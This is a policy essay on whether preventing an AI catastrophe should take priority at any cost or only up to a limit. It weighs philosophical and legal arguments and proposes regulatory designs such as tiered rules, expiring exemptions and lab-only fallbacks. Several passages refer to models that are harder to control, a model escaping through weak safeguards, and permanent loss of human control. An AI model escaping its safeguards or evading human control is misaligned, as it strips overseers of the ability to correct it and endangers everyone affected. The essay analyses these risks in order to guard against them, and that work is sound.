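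Neither company has committed to such a halt. OpenAI says its safety requirements may delay releases, and Anthropic says it postponed a stage of training to strengthen safety. Anthropic also points out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, which is true of any model its researchers use every day. Holding these systems back would mean giving up much more than a seven-week delay does. A research version of Anthropic's Claude has already helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and specialists in computer-checked proofs say they have verified it.

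## Should the priority on preventing an AI catastrophe have a limit?

If OpenAI and Anthropic shelved their best unreleased models, they would lose revenue and also the help the models might give in proving theorems and finding new drugs. Whether a government should demand this depends partly on whether preventing a catastrophe takes priority at any cost or only up to a limit.

### The case for no limit

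1. Extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, would leave nobody able to compensate the victims or to learn from the mistake.
2. People who would gain from an exception will press for it, and will sometimes get it when they shouldn't.
3. Holding back costs most when AI promises most, and the most promising systems may also be the most dangerous. A limit would then remove the protection when people need it most.
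4. So the priority should have no limit.

Few people would dispute the point about compensation and learning, which also makes a good limit harder to find. English courts have had more than 70 years to work out what "grossly disproportionate" means, and a judge who gets it wrong can be corrected in a later case. A government that set K too low for extinction might never get the chance to correct its mistake. That is a good reason to start with a very high K, but it doesn't follow that there should be no K at all. People accept some risk of death when they drive to work, even though nobody could compensate them for dying.

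Draper (2016), in *Human Survival, Risk, and Law*, argues for a nearly unlimited priority, though his subject is overconsumption, pollution and population growth. He would replace cost-benefit analysis with two filters, based on Keating's safe-level and feasibility standards. If people can live without an activity that poses a significant risk to human survival, the safety filter removes that risk regardless of cost. His example is a worldwide ban on making CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If people cannot live without the activity, the feasibility filter requires them to reduce the risk as far as they practically can.

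Draper's reason is that no amount of property can be exchanged for life, which he sometimes describes as infinitely valuable. Infinite value causes the same problem here as with the climate boundary, because a 1 percent chance of saving humanity would be worth as much as a 99 percent chance. The filters avoid this problem by putting survival first in the order of decisions.

Draper also has some evidence that ignoring costs can work out well. Congress based the air-quality standards of the 1970 Clean Air Act on public health, without weighing the cost. The Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that from 1970 to 1990 the law brought benefits of more than $20 trillion, over forty times its cost. But this shows only that cleaning the air was worth the cost. The Clean Water Act of 1972 aimed to end all water pollution by 1985, which was impossible, and Draper accepts the criticism that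 unreachable goals can make people lose respect for a law.

The worry that exceptions widen under pressure also has support. The national-security exception in the Endangered Species Act went unused for 47 years and then covered a whole industry. Anthropic's exception began as a narrow emergency clause and ended up at the center of its policy. But rules without exceptions have given way too. Congress amended the Act five years after passing it, and Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly rejected the excuse that the company later adopted. People who cannot get an exception can try to get the rule repealed, which removes the protection in every case. An absolute rule is therefore safer only if it is harder to repeal than an exception would be to abuse, which might be true of a treaty but isn't true of a company policy.

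The argument about timing is the strongest of the three. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government will give up at most 20 units of output for safety, and that an analyst using ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a catastrophe as a loss of 2,000 units.

| AI system | Promised gain | Chance of catastrophe | Cost-benefit analysis | Priority with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 5 | 0.1% | allow (net gain of 3) | refuse |
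| Strong | 15 | 1% | refuse (net loss of 5) | refuse |
| Most powerful | 60 | 10% | refuse (net loss of 140) | escape clause applies |

The bounded priority forbids the system that the analyst would allow and no longer applies to the one she would reject most firmly, but only if gains and dangers rise together. Reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best unreleased models are also harder to control suggest that they may.

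The gain is also a forecast, and the developer often supplies it. A company can trigger the escape clause just by predicting a gain of 60 instead of 15. These are serious objections to measuring cost by promised gains, but a government could measure cost another way.

### The case for a limit

1. Every course of action carries some chance of catastrophe, so an absolute rule will sometimes demand enormous sacrifices for a tiny difference in risk.
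2. Holding AI back could also lead to a catastrophe.
3. People with different moral views can agree on a conditional rule more easily than on an absolute one.
4. So the priority should have a limit.

Tiny differences in risk cause trouble for every rule, including the absolute one. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The Devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. Then he offers a hundred years at about 99.8 percent, and so on. Each swap seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

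Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of three faults: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. Under a reckless theory, people should give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Under a timid theory, they may turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis writes that it would be timid, for example, to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you hold a lottery ticket.

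An absolute priority on survival is timid, since it rules out any gain that adds a tiny risk. A cost limit doesn't fix this. If the government measures cost from the best available option, its choices can go in circles, as they did with options A, B and C. If it measures from a fixed baseline, the limit becomes a floor. Once people have reached the floor, the government will again refuse any further gain, however large, that adds a tiny risk. The limit does help when protection would push people below the floor.

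The philosophical blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge. People managed without it for most of history and can stop using it when it gives absurd results. This is sensible advice for an individual, but a government that follows it has to decide in advance who may set the rule aside and on what grounds, which amounts to writing an escape clause.

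The claim that danger lies on both sides is also a weaker objection to an absolute rule than it seems. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a strong duty of precaution forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every choice creates some risk. This argument defeats a rule that counts only the danger from AI, but not one that counts the total risk of extinction. Suppose humanity faces a 2 percent chance of extinction this century from other causes, and advanced AI would halve that risk but add 0.5 percentage points of its own. The total would fall to about 1.5 percent, so an absolute priority on survival would require people to build the AI.

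The harder case is a loss that falls short of extinction. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a strong world government that could reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but would lock in authoritarian control, making all of future civilization 5 percent less valuable. If surviving without that government is worth 100, the status quo has an expected value of 99 and the world government 95. Someone who gave survival absolute priority would still choose the world government.

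This example is an objection to maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome". An outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe, which means extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* traces the idea to an earlier paper in which Bostrom argued that utilitarians who count all future people should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". A 5 percent loss would not be drastic, so maxipok gives no weight to preventing it. MacAskill and Assadi think the rule assumes that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. If that were true, there would be few intermediate losses for it to leave out.

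Bostrom wrote that maxipok was at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". A reader quoted this on the Effective Altruism Forum in reply to *Against Maxipok*, and argued that a rule of thumb cannot simply be false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. This is a fair defense of Bostrom. It also means that he never proposed a priority without exceptions, and he leaves open when people should depart from the rule.

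Draper's answer is more definite. In a footnote about a world that had banned cars, he would permit a trip only if refusing it created a danger of the same kind and at least as great, as with some trips for food and medical care. Applied to AI, this rule would excuse a government that accepted some risk because holding back was more likely to end in catastrophe, but not a company that wanted to protect its revenue. People would still dispute whether deaths during a delay could ever equal a chance of extinction, and the models of Jones and Bostrom show how much the answer depends on assumptions.

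The argument from agreement relies on the kind of coalition that Randall described. Shulman and Thornley, who oppose imposing extreme sacrifices on citizens for the sake of future people, add that a catastrophe policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy that demanded such sacrifices. If they are right, a limit would reduce safety only slightly.

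Their claim is most plausible for measures like monitoring, research and safeguards, which are cheap compared with the lives at stake. It is less plausible for a long halt to AI. In Jones's calculations, the highest acceptable risk ranged from about 1 percent to 99 percent depending on the assumptions, so two governments using cost-benefit analysis could reach opposite decisions about a halt.

An absolute rule can also win wide agreement if its scope is narrow. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which makes no exception for cost. Signing a statement is easier than living with a ban. Still, the argument from agreement supports a limit less than its advocates suggest, because people disagree most about where to set the limit when protection is expensive.

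### How much do the gains matter?

Neither case settles the question, because both leave open how much people would lose by holding back. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting Rawls, made the size of that loss central to his conditions for using maximin, the same rule as minimax but stated in terms of gains. The table takes these conditions from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* and applies them to AI.

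| Gardiner's condition | Does advanced AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can give reliable probabilities | Largely, since existing estimates are informed opinions |
| People care relatively little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees | Disputed |
| The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes | Yes, if extinction is possible |
| The threats are realistic | Many AI researchers think so |

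Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would choose the second, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot. The choice would be much harder if the first option offered a possible cure for a dying child instead of the extra $50.

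Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks AI is more like the harder choice, because removing its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he defends maximin against economists' frequent objection that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow it, replying that the objection assumes known odds. He also doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10 percent or 60 percent.

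Sunstein would have officials consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it, instead of the odds. Suppose one option could turn out between −5 and 10, and another between −6 and 15. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, the first, more cautious option is attractive. If the difference is trivial, the second is better. This method works well when either the extra harm in the worst case or the forgone gain is small. With AI, both may be enormous, so the method does not settle the question.

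Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, had also urged caution about regulating technologies that offer an uncertain chance of a "miracle", the opposite of a worst case. He thinks earlier uses of maximin against nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date. These examples are a useful warning that worst-case arguments can become outdated, though the risk of human extinction was not the main objection to either technology.

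Jones's work suggests that Gardiner's condition holds for extra wealth, which adds little to the well-being of people who are already rich, but not for longer lives. A rich country could therefore reasonably refuse to risk extinction for profits or growth, while still counting the deaths that delaying AI would cause. In a poor country, growth saves lives, so an official would have to count those lives too.

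The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's condition differently. On his reading, people care little for the gains when the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. This makes the condition much easier to meet, but someone who doubts the priority on preventing catastrophe will also doubt that no gain could outweigh one. The assumption is especially doubtful for medical gains, since deaths from disease and deaths in a catastrophe are the same kind of harm. Precautionary rules also face formal objections, even when the values at stake can't be compared. Martin Peterson proved that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria for good decisions, and Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extended his results to cases where values are incomparable and probabilities are missing.

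### Designs between the two

*There is no core to precaution* argues, in reply to Gardiner, that no single rule can capture precaution, and cites the varied practices that keep navigation safe. A government could likewise combine several provisions against an AI catastrophe.

The priority on preventing an AI catastrophe could be absolute for extinction or permanent loss of control, and conditional for harm that people can recover from. American law on critical habitat already works this way, since officials may leave land out for economic reasons unless the species would die out as a result. For AI, the strictness of safeguards against fraud or ordinary cyberattacks could depend partly on cost, but no amount of revenue could justify a risk of extinction. The absolute part would belong in the upper tier that Norton and Toman proposed.

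One system can cause both kinds of harm, which makes the division hard to apply. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one such catastrophe in five would be permanent, so the chance of permanent loss is 0.2 percent. If the absolute rule covers that chance, cost is never considered, but a rule that ignores it is not absolute. The government would have to state which risks of permanent loss are too small to count, and developers would have every reason to argue that theirs were among them. The division would still be useful for the many AI harms that have no plausible connection with extinction.

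Another option is to measure cost from present living standards. Refusing the most powerful system in the table above would take away nothing that people already have, so the escape clause would not apply, whatever benefits the developer forecast. Randall's exception for severe deprivation would still protect people whom a safety rule made destitute. For most new systems, measuring cost this way would leave the priority on preventing catastrophe with almost no limit.

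This baseline treats the roughly 62 million deaths a year as normal, including any that a new system might have prevented. Officials could count the preventable ones when a developer had good evidence, such as clinical trial results, that its system would save lives. The governments of very poor countries could also fairly object to a rule that treated their present poverty as the starting point.

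The baseline also moves, because once hospitals and banks depend on a system, withdrawing it does lower living standards. Companies would therefore have a reason to spread their systems quickly. The Endangered Species Act partly addresses a similar problem by denying exemptions to applicants who have made irreversible commitments that rule out safer alternatives. A rule like this for AI could exclude the cost of ending any dependence that a company created after regulators had warned it of a danger.

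Exemptions could also expire, so that none outlasted its reason, as the one for Gulf drilling may. An AI developer that had to reapply every year would have to show that its reasons still held. How much a review should change depends on why officials focused on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons. Some people focus on it because they cannot assign precise probabilities, and this reason weakens as evidence comes in. Others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds, so better estimates would not remove their reason.

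An expiry date works only while the developer controls the model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The risk also adds up with each renewal, and each renewal may be harder to refuse than the last because more customers will rely on the system.

Whoever decides whether an exception applies should not profit from it. Under the company policies, the developer usually decides for itself. The Endangered Species Committee has granted only two exemptions since 1978 under its ordinary procedure, which requires five votes from outside officials. An outside body would still depend on developers for much of its evidence and could come under political pressure, as the committee allegedly did in 1992. Governments also have their own interest in AI, through tax revenue and military uses.

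Independent officials also have their own incentives. Draper notes that public health officials may stay quiet about a 10 percent chance of disaster because they could lose their jobs over a false alarm. An AI safety panel might instead be too cautious, since the public would blame it for an accident but might never hear of a cure it had delayed.

Draper, following Keating, would have officials judge whole classes of cases, because a single case, such as one car trip, always looks harmless. This would help when AI companies each claim to add only a little danger. If five companies each create a 1 percent risk, the panel would consider the combined 4.9 percent and treat all five alike. It would also have to add up the cost of refusing all five, which makes an exception easier to justify if the limit is a fixed sum.

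Finally, the law could require a least-breach fallback, under which a developer granted an exception would still have to take the safest course that the limit allows. Draper's feasibility filter has the same aim. If a government found it intolerable to give up an AI system that designs medicines, it could permit the system only in secure laboratories, without public access or an internet connection. This would improve on Google DeepMind's 2025 exception, which set no minimum for the remaining safeguards.

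However, partial safeguards may achieve little. If a model can escape through either of two weak points, closing only one may hardly reduce the danger. The fallback can also lead to a terrible choice when every safer option costs too much, as option D showed earlier. A government could prevent this by setting a ceiling on the risk it will accept, whatever the cost. Cost would then limit the priority only when the risk is below that ceiling.
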